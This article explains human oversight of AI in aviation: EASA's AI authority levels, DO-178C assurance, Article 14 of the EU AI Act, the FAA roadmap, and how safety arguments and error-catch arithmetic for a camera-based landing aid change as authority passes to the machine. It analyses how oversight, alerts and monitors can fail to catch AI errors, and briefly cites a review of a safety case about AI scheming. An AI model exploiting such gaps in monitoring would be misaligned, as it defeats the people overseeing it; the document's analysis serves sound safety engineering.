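# Human oversight of AI in safety-critical aviation, from assistance to autonomous operation

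## What does human oversight of AI mean in aviation?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's ability to understand, monitor, correct or stop an AI system while it is in use. In aviation, that person may be an engineer checking a stress calculation, a pilot, an air traffic controller or a government inspector. The AI may be anything from a program that searches regulations to one that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Aviation's established method for showing that machinery is safe was designed for parts that wear out and software that people write line by line. It is poorly suited to AI that learns from data, and a common response is to have a person monitor the AI. How well this works depends on which errors the person can detect and correct.

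The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft for the EU, has published guidance on AI since 2021. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed areas where industry is exploring AI, including assistance to aircrew and controllers, drone operations, predictive maintenance and safety data analysis. EASA's March 2024 concept paper has more specific examples: a visual landing guidance system, an automatic taxi system, a program that suggests radio frequencies to pilots, and another that looks for damage in X-ray images.

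### Tools on the ground, systems in operation

AI is used in aviation in two settings. In the first, an AI tool helps people produce an aircraft or the evidence that it is safe. It might draft requirements, propose the shape of a part or sort documents. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (Stoppa, 2025) describes a tool meant to help makers of new propulsion systems handle the many regulations, certification specifications and company standards they face. In the second setting, an AI system flies, guides or separates aircraft in operation, or advises the person who does.

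Who can catch an AI error, and how long they have, depends on the setting. A wrong load figure from an AI tool may stay in a report for months, where colleagues and inspectors can find it. If nobody does, the error is built into every aircraft of that type. A wrong steering command takes effect within seconds, and only the people on duty can catch it.

A design engineer who uses an AI tool can redo the calculation by another method, compare the result with a test, or ask whether it makes physical sense, usually before anyone else relies on it. A safety analyst works out how the aircraft could fail and how bad each failure would be. The analyst can check an AI tool's list of hazards against the system's drawings and past accidents, though a missing hazard is harder to spot than a mistaken entry. The certification authority's staff get involved later and see less of the work. They read plans,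 sample the evidence, witness some of the tests, and approve or reject the design. Because they depend on what the applicant shows them, EASA suggests that authorities ask early what documents, audit access and test evidence they will need.

In operation, a pilot can compare an AI system's output with the instruments, the view outside and the controller's instructions. The pilot may have minutes to do this in cruise but only a second or two near the ground. A controller has radar, radio and a record of each flight, and can reject a proposed route until the aircraft must turn. A remote operator supervises an uncrewed aircraft from the ground and has only the information from its sensors and data link, which arrives with a slight delay. EASA grades AI systems from Level 0 to Level 3 by how much authority the end user, the person who works with the system in operation, keeps. At Level 3, EASA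 (2026) foresees new types of operation in which that person is remote or absent.

### How aviation shows that an aircraft is safe

Safety engineers start from effects. They list what the aircraft has to do, ask what would happen if each function failed or misbehaved, and grade the results, which they call failure conditions. For large aeroplanes the usual scale looks like this:

| Failure condition | Effect on the aircraft and the people in it | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly | Assurance level |
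|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to do its tasks reliably | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

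A failure with no effect on safety gets level E and no target. Authorities accept higher probabilities for small aircraft.

Regulators based the limit for catastrophic failures on the records of earlier airliners, which suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of those accidents caused by failures of the aircraft's systems. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident per ten million flight hours from all such failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, a number they admitted was arbitrary, and divided 10⁻⁷ by 100 to get a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each.

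One aircraft would have to fly continuously for more than 100,000 years to log a billion hours, so engineers don't rely on flying to show that a design meets the target. They calculate how often its systems are expected to fail from the failure rates of components and the arrangement of backups, and they must also show that no single failure can be catastrophic. These calculations already include people. An analyst may assume that the pilot will respond to a failure, but must show that the pilot will get a warning and can reasonably be expected to act on it.

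This arithmetic works for parts that fail at random, but not for design mistakes, which are present in every copy of the product from the first day and appear whenever the right conditions occur. Engineers therefore don't assign a failure rate to software. They control mistakes through rigorous development, and the assurance level in the last column of the table is the degree of rigour required.

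Two industry standards divide the job. ARP4754B, from the engineering society SAE International, covers the aircraft and its systems. Engineers following it identify the failure conditions, write requirements for each system, check that they are correct and complete, and assign an assurance level to each function and component. A component can sometimes have a lower level than the function it serves if a second, independent component would also have to go wrong. DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA, applies once engineers have assigned a requirement and a level to a piece of software.

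Under DO-178C, developers break each requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code from them. They record the links between requirements and code, so that a reviewer can trace any requirement to the code that fulfils it, and any code to the requirement behind it. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code the tests exercise. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for. At level A the standard sets 71 objectives, and someone other than the author must check 30 of them. At level D the numbers are 26 and 2. Conventional assurance therefore already includes a good deal of human oversight, but it happens before the software flies and depends on a competent reader being able to follow the code.

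### Why a trained model fits badly

For example, a landing guidance system might have to find the runway in a camera image. Nobody knows how to describe a runway's appearance in requirements detailed enough for a programmer to turn into code. Developers instead collect many images, label the runways in them, and let an optimisation procedure adjust the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels well enough.

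The program that multiplies those numbers together is short, and DO-178C handles it without much trouble. Almost every line runs on the first image, so tests can easily reach full code coverage while revealing almost nothing about how the system will behave. The numbers determine whether it mistakes a motorway for a runway, and a reviewer cannot link any one of them to a specific requirement.

According to EASA, flowing requirements down, as developers do for conventional software, may not fully describe the behaviour of a learned model, and that behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process. The difficulties listed in its concept paper include unintended behaviour, training data that do not represent real conditions, and the limits of human comprehension of such models. A reviewer can still ask useful questions about how the model was trained, such as how many of the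 training images show a wet runway at dusk, but the answers do not provide code that the reviewer can read. EASA has built a discipline called learning assurance around these questions.

The problem applies more to learned models than to AI as a whole. EASA reports that some applicants have returned to AI based on explicit rules and stored knowledge because aviation's safety standards are so high. For applicants who continue with learned models, human oversight is a tempting substitute for the missing evidence.

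### Five conditions for meaningful oversight

In its September 2026 paper, EASA told authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The agency asks for a clear and workable role, with training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery all settled, and suggests that authorities ask whether the role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. This is good advice, but an applicant could agree with all of it and still have an overseer who catches nothing. Meaningful oversight is a stricter standard with five conditions, each of which an evaluator can test.

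The person overseeing the AI needs information that would look different if the AI were wrong. A display that shows only the AI's conclusion is not enough, however clear it is. They need the competence to interpret this information, including some idea of how this particular system tends to fail. They need enough time after the first sign of an error to notice it, decide what to do and act before the error can no longer be corrected. They also need the authority to reject or stop the AI without another party's approval. Formal authority can be ineffective if the controls do not allow a takeover, or if managers punish the delay that a takeover causes.

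An overseer can meet the other conditions and still miss most errors. The last condition is therefore a demonstrated rate of catching errors, measured by giving representative people realistic errors under working conditions and counting how many they catch. The test must also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error without being useful.

Suppose an AI system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 flight hours, and the pilot catches nine out of ten. Dangerous errors then get through once in 10,000 hours. If each uncaught error would destroy the aircraft, the pilot could miss no more than one error in a million to reach 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and no experiment with people could be large enough to show that. A catch rate of 90% might be adequate where the worst outcome is a minor failure condition. The catch rate needed therefore depends on how often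 the AI errs and how bad the error is.

### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the general European rule on human oversight of high-risk AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it.

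This covers information and authority well. It covers competence only partly, but a separate duty requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with suitable training. Time is at best implied by the word "effectively". Article 14 sets no required rate of catching errors. Its closest thing to a numerical standard is a rule that two people must separately confirm an identification made by a remote biometric system, which sets the number of checkers but not how well they must check.

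Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act's obligation on providers to enable awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce. They also find that the Act does not deal adequately with design and working context as causes of the bias. For example, a pilot's display may encourage automation bias even if the pilot knows about it.

The stop button described in Article 14 is also poorly suited to flight. It is meant to bring a system to a halt in a safe state, but an aircraft at cruising altitude has no such state. Stopping the AI in cruise means that a pilot or another system must take over immediately, so the takeover needs as much supporting evidence as the button does.

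Article 14 does not bind aircraft makers directly. Section B of the Act's Annex I, in the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists the EU's civil aviation regulation only as far as it concerns uncrewed aircraft and their equipment. For high-risk systems in Section B products, the amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, leaves only a few of the Act's articles in force, and these do not include Article 14. Its requirement applies to aviation indirectly, because the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* shows that the 2026 amendments added that duty to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation. An engineering tool is not a component of the aircraft, so most tools seem to fall outside this wording.

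EASA has to turn "take into account" into requirements an applicant can comply with. Its November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, responds to the EU AI Act with detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA could still use these specifications to settle what Article 14 of the Act leaves open, including how well an overseer must perform.

### Who checks what in a control room

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the five conditions. Its framework, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others, defines oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce risk. It judges effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

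They treat monitoring as a problem of detecting signals, which succeeds only if the relevant cues are available in time and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. Intervention then requires an overseer with the permission, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible in the circumstances. These conditions include information, competence, time and authority, though under other names. They also warn about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

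One framework separates oversight into three layers by what each looks at. Real-time overseers deal with single outputs before harm occurs. Systemic overseers look for patterns across many outputs and redesign or retrain the system. Compliance overseers enforce rules and contracts.

One of Gaube and colleagues' four worked examples is air traffic control with AI that predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, forecasts each aircraft's path, warns of collisions and recommends ways to avoid them. The controller watches one sector continuously, compares the AI's output with radar and flight records, and can accept, change or override a recommendation or switch the function off. The supervisor watches the load across sectors and splits or merges them. Safety engineers and developers review logs and replays weekly or monthly for trends, and immediately after an incident. Compliance officers audit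 the whole arrangement and can suspend a system. Gaube and colleagues say real-time oversight could fail if controllers have too much to do, or if controller and supervisor are unclear about who is responsible for what.

Their own description suggests a third. They note that with the AI predicting flight paths, controllers no longer have to rely on simulating them mentally. This is the system's benefit but also a loss, because a controller's own estimate of where two aircraft will be in five minutes is one of the few independent checks on the AI's prediction.

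The example is also weakest on the condition that Article 14 leaves out. Gaube and colleagues count each decision to accept or override a suggestion as an act of oversight, but a controller who accepts every suggestion without reading it would generate the same record as one who checks each suggestion and finds it sound. Their main measure of success is the number and severity of safety incidents, although errors that cause no incident are also logged. A year with few incidents could mean that controllers caught the AI's mistakes, or that the AI made very few and the controllers would have missed them. To tell which, someone would have to compare the logged errors with how controllers responded to each one, or introduce errors in a simulator and see who notices.

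## How do regulators grade the authority given to an AI system?

EASA's AI levels grade a system by the function it performs for its end user and by how much authority the end user keeps. Authority here means the ability to make a decision without the other party's approval. The levels distinguish, for example, a controller who can reject every suggestion from an AI system from a drone operator who receives only alarms from it.

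Levels 1A to 3B in the table below come from Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper (March 2024), which classifies Level 3 systems but has no guidance for them yet. Issue 02 has no Level 0, so that row follows EASA's September 2026 wording.

| AI level | What the system does | Authority of the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information automatically, with no direct end-user interaction and no link to a decision | Not graded, since no end user works with it directly |
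| 1A: human augmentation | Helps the end user acquire or analyse information | Full |
| 1B: human assistance | Helps the end user make a decision | Full |
| 2A: human-AI cooperation | Decides and acts automatically, directed by the end user | Full |
| 2B: human-AI collaboration | Decides and acts automatically, supervised by the end user | Partial |
| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically, safeguarded by the end user | Limited, upon alerting |
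| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically, with no supervision | None, since there is no end user |

EASA defines the terms that separate the upper levels. A person who *directs* a system can monitor its tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. A person who *supervises* a system can also monitor its tasks and intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions in relative independence. EASA's definition of supervision doesn't mention cross-checking each decision, which is the main thing the end user loses between 2A and 2B. A person who *safeguards* a system can override selected decisions and actions after an alert, when safety or security requires it, and may then take back partial or full authority. A *non-supervised* system has no end user, so nobody can override it.

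### Where the levels come from

EASA built the scheme on a model from human factors research that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. The model divides the work a machine can take over into four functions, which correspond to four stages of human information processing. Information acquisition is sensing and recording data. Information analysis is working out what the data mean, including what is likely to happen next. Decision-making is choosing among options, and action implementation is carrying out the choice. A designer can automate each function to a different degree.

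A later research project, HARVIS, separated functions in which the machine supports a person from functions the machine performs automatically. EASA adopted that split, so the table uses "helps" for Level 1 and "automatically" from Level 2 up. EASA then divided the automatic functions by what the end user can still do about them.

The 2000 model gives a system four separate settings, one for each function, and the designer judges them mainly by their effects on human performance, such as workload and complacency. EASA condenses the settings into one grade and deals with human performance elsewhere in its guidance. One grade is much easier for a regulator to use, but it loses some information. Two systems at Level 2A can leave a pilot in quite different positions. One might base its decisions on instruments the pilot can also read, and the other on camera images the pilot never sees.

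### One landing aid at every level

Issue 02 assigns AI levels only to systems that contain a machine-learning model, such as one trained to find runways in images from a camera in an airliner's nose. Airliners have had automatic landing systems for decades, but those made entirely of conventional software have no AI level.

The software is at Level 0 if it only sorts and stores the images in the background, and at Level 1A once it outlines the runway on the pilot's display. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary by the blogger mefby of the opening chapters of EASA's newest draft, puts the boundary at direct contact with an end user. The pilot still judges whether the approach is going well and decides how to respond.

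The next version displays a recommendation to land or to go around, which means climbing away for another attempt. This moves it from 1A to 1B because it now supports a decision, even one with only two options. EASA's example is a program that suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot confirms or corrects.

At Level 2A, the system carries out the chosen action while the pilot monitors it. This level differs from Level 1B by including automatic decisions and actions, and EASA places two different arrangements in it. In the first, the pilot decides to land and the system sets up the aircraft for the approach. In the second, the system decides at decision height, the point at which a crew must go around unless it can see enough of the runway to land. The pilot can overrule that decision, but accepts it by doing nothing. EASA counts both arrangements as full authority for the pilot. The second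 doesn't fit well with EASA's own definition, because a system that continues the landing unless somebody stops it isn't waiting for approval.

At Level 2B the pilot and the system share the work of landing. The system might manage speed while the pilot steers, and they might swap some of these tasks when a crosswind picks up. Unlike a Level 2A system, it takes over some authority on decisions, shares an understanding of the situation with the pilot and can redistribute tasks in real time. EASA's example is a "virtual co-pilot" that talks with the pilot in ordinary language on an aircraft with a reduced crew.

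EASA is not entirely clear about how much the pilot can do at this level. It makes the ability to intervene in every decision or action a strong prerequisite for all of Level 2. Yet in its example of a shared descent, the system manages speed and the pilot does not interfere with the throttles. Perhaps EASA means that the pilot could interfere but normally wouldn't. Even so, a pilot who normally leaves the throttles alone may be slow to notice when the system has set them wrongly.

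A Level 3A version lands the aircraft while a remote operator is on call. The operator can no longer intervene in everything, and overrides the system only when safety requires it. EASA gives the example of someone supervising a fleet of drones who terminates one drone's flight after an alert. This step changes oversight more than the earlier ones. Suppose the landing aid mistakes a taxiway for the runway with high confidence. A pilot looking out of the window might notice, but the remote operator has no reason to look, because the system has detected nothing wrong and sent no alert.

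At Level 3B, the system lands with nobody on call. For now, Levels 3A and 3B differ only in whether there is an end user. EASA wrote in 2024 that it would refine this distinction when it developed guidance for Level 3. An applicant who is unsure which of two levels applies to a system should assume the higher one.

### Tasks change hands in flight, but the level stays put

Pilots routinely hand tasks to automation and take them back. To describe this, EASA distinguishes an allocation scheme from an allocation pattern. The scheme is the set of tasks the designers allow to pass between the person and the system. The pattern is the set of tasks the system has at a given moment.

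EASA illustrates this with a system that manages altitude. Its scheme might include only the flaps, the horizontal control surfaces, the thrust and the autopilot's reference altitude. Within that scheme, the pattern might consist only of monitoring and adjusting speed to hold altitude in cruise, but grow to include flaps, thrust and the aircraft's attitude during the initial climb.

The scheme is fixed at both 2A and 2B. At 2A the patterns are also set in advance, so a pilot can learn in training which tasks the system will have in each phase of flight. At 2B the pattern can change as the pilot and system work, so the pilot has to keep track of who is doing each task as well as whether the system is doing its tasks correctly. This is presumably why EASA treats communication as essential for collaboration (2B) but not for cooperation (2A).

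The AI level stays the same through these changes. It is based on the highest capability the system offers, even if the crew seldom uses it. If the landing aid can share tasks at Level 2B, it remains a 2B system even when the crew asks it only to outline the runway. An ordinary automation scale would rate it lower for that flight. EASA keeps the level fixed because it helps determine what the developer must demonstrate before the system enters service, and the developer can't do more work each time a pilot selects a more powerful mode.

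EASA also tells applicants to classify the high-level task that the person and the system perform together, and to avoid splitting the system into small functions. For example, a landing aid might sharpen each camera image automatically, with no pilot checking the result. Classified on its own, that step would look like a non-supervised system at Level 3B. EASA considers this over-classification, because nobody intended the pilot to supervise image sharpening.

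This is sensible, but some of the small functions that an end user never sees determine what the user gets to decide. EASA notes that a system may show only some of the possible options and still count as Level 1B. For example, a program that helps a crew choose a diversion airport might find twelve within range and display only three. The crew would have full authority to choose among those three, but could not question the removal of the other nine unless the display offered a way to see them.

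### A low level can still be dangerous

An AI level describes how the person and the system divide the work. Engineers separately assess criticality, meaning how bad the consequences of a failure could be, using the failure conditions and assurance levels they already use for other equipment.

The landing aid shows why a system's level of authority must be assessed separately from the severity of its failures. The simplest version only outlines a runway, so it is at Level 1A. But if it mistakenly outlines a taxiway in poor visibility and the crew follows the outline, the aircraft could land on top of another one. A system that dims the cabin lights in cruise unsupervised would be at Level 3B, but its worst failure might have no effect on safety.

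EASA uses both an AI system's authority and its safety impact to decide which objectives an applicant has to meet. In *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, EASA describes authority as the basis of its classification and safety impact as an additional criterion, as with classical systems. For now, it also excludes trained models from the two highest assurance levels, whatever their AI level. A Level 1 system is therefore not necessarily low risk, although the word "assistance" may suggest it is.

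### What the level doesn't measure

EASA's definitions describe what an end user is able to do, but not how often or how well they do it.

An AI system's level establishes only one of the five conditions for meaningful oversight, authority, and only as the designer intended it. For example, two hypothetical landing aids both outline the runway, are at Level 1A and leave the pilot with full authority. One of them draws a thick coloured box that hides the painted markings underneath. In simulator trials, each aid outlines a taxiway instead of the runway on 100 approaches. Pilots reject the false outline only 40 times with the aid that hides the markings, compared with 95 times with the other.

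The definitions also leave out how much time the pilot has to intervene. An airliner on a normal approach descends at roughly 700 feet a minute, so it would reach the ground about 17 seconds after passing a decision height of 200 feet, and about four seconds after passing 50 feet. If a system wrongly decides to continue at 200 feet, the pilot has some chance to overrule it, but at 50 feet the pilot has very little opportunity to use the same formal authority.

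EASA's concept paper has separate objectives for explaining outputs to end users, designing the interface and managing errors, and which of these apply depends partly on the level. This is a reasonable use of the levels, which EASA doesn't present as a measure of oversight. It is a mistake to cite the level itself as evidence, for example by arguing that a system needs less assurance because it is "only" at 2A and the pilot can always override it. The 2A label means that the design includes an override, but the applicant still has to show that pilots would use it in time.

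### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. The roadmap is built on seven principles, such as gaining experience in lower-risk applications first and using existing aviation requirements unless they prove inadequate. It doesn't grade AI systems by how they share authority with a person.

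One principle in the FAA's roadmap is "Avoid Personification". The FAA wants developers to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer, and it avoids human-centred language in the roadmap, including any mention of trust in AI. In the FAA's view, an AI system can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a co-pilot or part of crew resource management, the way a crew coordinates and shares its work. EASA's leading example of Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot that shares goals with the pilot, so the two agencies disagree at least about vocabulary.

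The FAA gives two safety reasons for its choice of words. First, when automation takes over a task from a person, responsibility for that task moves to the system's designer, and calling the system a colleague can obscure this. Second, a pilot who thinks of the system as a person may expect it to fail like one, but its malfunctions are notably different. Avinash Pinto of MITRE, a US research organisation, made much the same point in Halldale's *Sorry, Siri. Apologies, Alexa. You Cannot Be a Virtual Co-Pilot*, warning that pilots could misjudge the automation when they operate or troubleshoot it.

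The argument about errors seems to me the stronger one for oversight, because a person's expectations affect where they look.

An unsure co-pilot usually sounds unsure, but a trained model can produce a wrong answer in exactly the same format as a right one. EASA partly acknowledges that human terms don't fit AI systems. It notes that these systems have a "situation representation" rather than situation awareness, and that it writes "shared situation awareness" only for ease of reading.

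The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would limit AI's authority more strictly than the FAA. In Halldale's article on the European proposal, it argues that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and warns against rules that could be read as granting AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical settings. This objection clearly applies to EASA's Level 2B and above, where the end user no longer has full authority. It arguably also applies to the version of Level 2A in which the system decides and the pilot may overrule it. The FAA accepts that AI may have some control authority over specific flight functions, provided the people who design and maintain it remain accountable.

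The most important distinction in the FAA's roadmap is between learned AI and learning AI. Learned AI stops changing before it enters service. Its developer can use data collected in service to train a new version, but each version must go through safety assurance before it flies. Learning AI keeps changing in service, so nobody can assess each version in advance, and the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA regards this as a research topic that may need new regulations.

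A pilot's knowledge of how a system tends to fail stays useful only while the system stays the same, and a landing aid that keeps learning could develop a new weakness from one day to the next. EASA takes a similar position. Issue 02 applies only to models that developers freeze before approval, and EASA told Halldale that its current proposal doesn't permit learning during certified operations.

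The FAA prefers to treat problems between people and automation as ordinary human factors issues, unless AI adds a risk that other automation lacks. This lets the agency rely on an existing discipline, but it makes the FAA's roadmap less useful than EASA's scheme for comparing a pilot's role with that of a remote operator on call.

### Where the rules stand

EASA's levels are not yet part of a binding European rule. *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) explains that EASA was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design that existing rules don't adequately cover. The levels can therefore affect a manufacturer's project before they become law.

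EASA took the first step towards law on 10 November 2025, when it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment. Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) that the notice applies to systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them (Levels 1 and 2 in EASA's scheme). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them as of September.

The proposal sets general standards, and a second proposal will adapt them to particular parts of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the planned year for the second proposal, but Ryan still described it as a future step in September. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the official description of the rulemaking task, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend, covering subjects from aircraft design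 to controllers' licences and ground handling. Much of what matters for oversight will depend on the second proposal. For example, a general standard can require training for end users, but someone still has to decide what a controller must practise before working with a Level 2B system.

Level 3 is further behind, with no proposed rule covering it yet. EASA's concept paper, which is guidance, first explores Level 3 in its proposed Issue 03, released on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August. The draft also adds symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. According to mefby, it introduces remote and delegated oversight for operations in which people are less involved.

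The July 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act set fixed delays for high-risk AI, replacing a delay that depended on the Commission's view of readiness, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. For high-risk AI in the regulated products of Annex I, the delay lasts until 2 August 2028, according to IntuitionLabs. That date doesn't bind aircraft makers to Article 14, which applies to them only through aviation rules. For an applicant with a landing aid, the relevant date is when those rules start to apply, and EASA is still working on them.

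## How does the safety argument change as authority passes to the machine?

Applicants for approval of an AI system have to give the authority reasons to believe that the system is safe. An assurance argument sets out those reasons in a structured form, and a safety case is the document that contains the argument. The main claim can stay the same from EASA's Level 1 to Level 3, but the reasons for believing it have to change because they depend on what a person can do when the AI is wrong.

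### What an assurance argument contains

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety argument into claims, reasoning and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, for example that a landing aid finds the runway on daylight approaches. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a record of 20,000 approaches on which the aid outlined the runway correctly. The reasoning explains why the evidence supports the claim, in this case because the recorded approaches resemble the ones airline crews will fly.

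Every argument also rests on assumptions, which the applicant takes as true without proving them, such as that someone will keep the camera lens clean. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt the argument. Some contradict the claim directly, such as an approach on which the aid outlined a motorway instead of a runway. Others show that the evidence doesn't adequately support the claim. If all 20,000 recordings show dry runways, the claim might still be true, but the recordings are poor evidence about rain.

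*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) used Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers list defeaters next to the claims they could undermine. The developer must then resolve each defeater, or assess the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable.

Lee and colleagues argue that AI makes traditional safety arguments harder to make, because they assume that engineers know in advance what a system should do and how it can fail. Developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it. They often have no agreed right answer to test against, and a supplier may change the model after approval. A landing aid avoids most of these problems, because surveyors know where the runway is, so every test image has a right answer, and EASA accepts only models that developers have frozen. The remaining difficulty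 is that nobody can trace the aid's behaviour back to its requirements, so the applicant has to argue statistically from a sample of approaches to all the approaches the aid will ever meet.

### One landing aid, five arguments

Suppose the landing aid sometimes reports the runway as being too far to one side, so that an aircraft following it would touch down partly off the pavement. Safety analysts rate this as a hazardous failure condition, which must not occur more than about once in ten million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). The main claim is then that the aid keeps these touchdowns within that limit under its declared operating conditions.

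EASA would not accept this application today. A hazardous failure condition calls for assurance level B, which EASA doesn't yet allow for trained models. For now, EASA also doesn't let applicants lower the assurance level for items inside the part of the system that contains the model. The example shows what an applicant would have to argue if EASA lifted those restrictions.

| AI level | Why a dangerous AI error would rarely cause a bad touchdown | Premise the argument depends on most |
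|---|---|---|
| 1B | The aid only recommends landing or going around, and the pilot rejects a wrong recommendation | The pilot has a way to judge the approach that doesn't come from the aid |
| 2A | The aid lands the aircraft while the pilot monitors it and can overrule it | The pilot notices the error and overrides the aid in time |
| 2B | The aid and the pilot share the landing, and the pilot can intervene in the aid's tasks | The pilot knows which tasks the aid has and still watches them |
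| 3A | The aid alerts a remote operator, who takes over or orders a go-around | The aid sends an alert when it is dangerously wrong |
| 3B | The aid is rarely wrong, and a separate monitor switches to a simpler backup when it is | The monitor detects the errors that the aid makes |

At Level 1B, the aid can do no harm until the pilot acts on its recommendation. If a distracted pilot ignores a mistaken recommendation, the mistake has no effect. This argument fails if the pilot has no other information to check the recommendation against. In haze, the pilot might see only the aid's outline of the runway, and comparing the recommendation with that outline is not an independent check because both come from the aid.

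At Level 2A, the aid lands the aircraft unless somebody stops it, so a distracted pilot lets its mistakes through. Simulator results from the Level 1B version therefore no longer support the safety claim, even if the camera, model and display are identical. A new trial has to record when pilots intervened as well as whether they did.

At Level 2B, the system can fail even when the image processing is correct, because of confusion over who is steering. Suppose the pilot hands the steering to the aid, takes it back in a gust and then tries to hand it over again. If the aid doesn't register the second handover, the aircraft drifts while the pilot waits for the aid to correct it. An applicant has to count these mix-ups among the dangerous errors. Some trials should include a change in the division of tasks shortly before something goes wrong.

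At Level 3A, the remote operator's skill makes no difference to an error that triggers no alert. The main premise of the safety argument is now about the machine, and engineers can test most of it without an operator. The operator matters after an alert, when they have to turn from another task, work out what is happening and choose a response.

At Level 3B, the safety argument depends on how often the aid is wrong, how often the monitor detects the error, and whether the backup can then complete or abandon the landing. It does not rely on an end user. People affect the outcome only through the design, testing and maintenance they did beforehand.

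### Putting numbers on the premises

A rough calculation shows how much each premise has to deliver. Let *e* be the rate of dangerous AI errors per flight hour, and *m* the chance that the person misses one when it occurs. Then:

hazard rate = *e* × *m*

If the aid makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours (*e* = 10⁻⁵) and pilots miss one in ten of these errors (*m* = 0.1), the hazard rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the target.

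The applicant can close the gap by reducing either the aid's error rate or the pilots' miss rate tenfold. To show with 95% confidence that pilots miss no more than 1% of errors, the pilots would have to catch 299 planted errors without missing any. A pilot who has met one planted error will look out for the next, so the test could need a different pilot for each error. To show with the same confidence that the aid makes no more than one dangerous error in a million hours, the applicant would need about three million representative hours without any. Testing the pilots is much cheaper, which may be one reason applicants find oversight attractive.

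At Level 3A, an error can get through in two ways. Suppose the aid alerts the operator to 95% of its dangerous errors, and the operator fails to deal with 10% of the alerts. All of the errors without an alert get through, and so do a tenth of the rest:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145

The hazard rate is then 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Better training alone can't bring it down to the target of 10⁻⁷, because even a perfect operator would miss the 5% of errors that trigger no alert, and those give a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Perfect alerts with the same operator would give 10⁻⁶. Meeting the target requires large improvements in both, such as alerts for 99.5% of errors and an operator who fails on one alert in 200.

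At Level 3B, a monitor that misses 1% of the errors gives 10⁻⁷, which just meets the target if the backup always works.

| Arrangement | Share of dangerous errors that get through | Hazard rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, 2A or 2B, pilot misses 10% | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3A, 95% alerted, 10% of responses fail | 0.145 | 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3B, monitor misses 1% | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The version with nobody watching does best here only because the example gives it a monitor ten times better than the pilot. These numbers are all invented, and real pilots would probably have a different *m* at each level. An applicant could also add the monitor to the 2A version and keep the pilot. If the two missed errors independently, only one error in a thousand would get through, for a rate of 10⁻⁸, but independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong.

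### Where the calculation can mislead

*m* has to describe the occasions when the AI is wrong. An average over all approaches can be badly misleading, because conditions that cause camera errors often also make those errors harder for the pilot to catch. Suppose pilots would miss 2% of errors in clear air and 60% in haze, and one approach in ten is hazy. Averaged over approaches, *m* is about 0.08. But if 80% of the aid's dangerous errors occur in haze, pilots miss 48% of them, and the hazard rate is about six times the rate calculated from the average.

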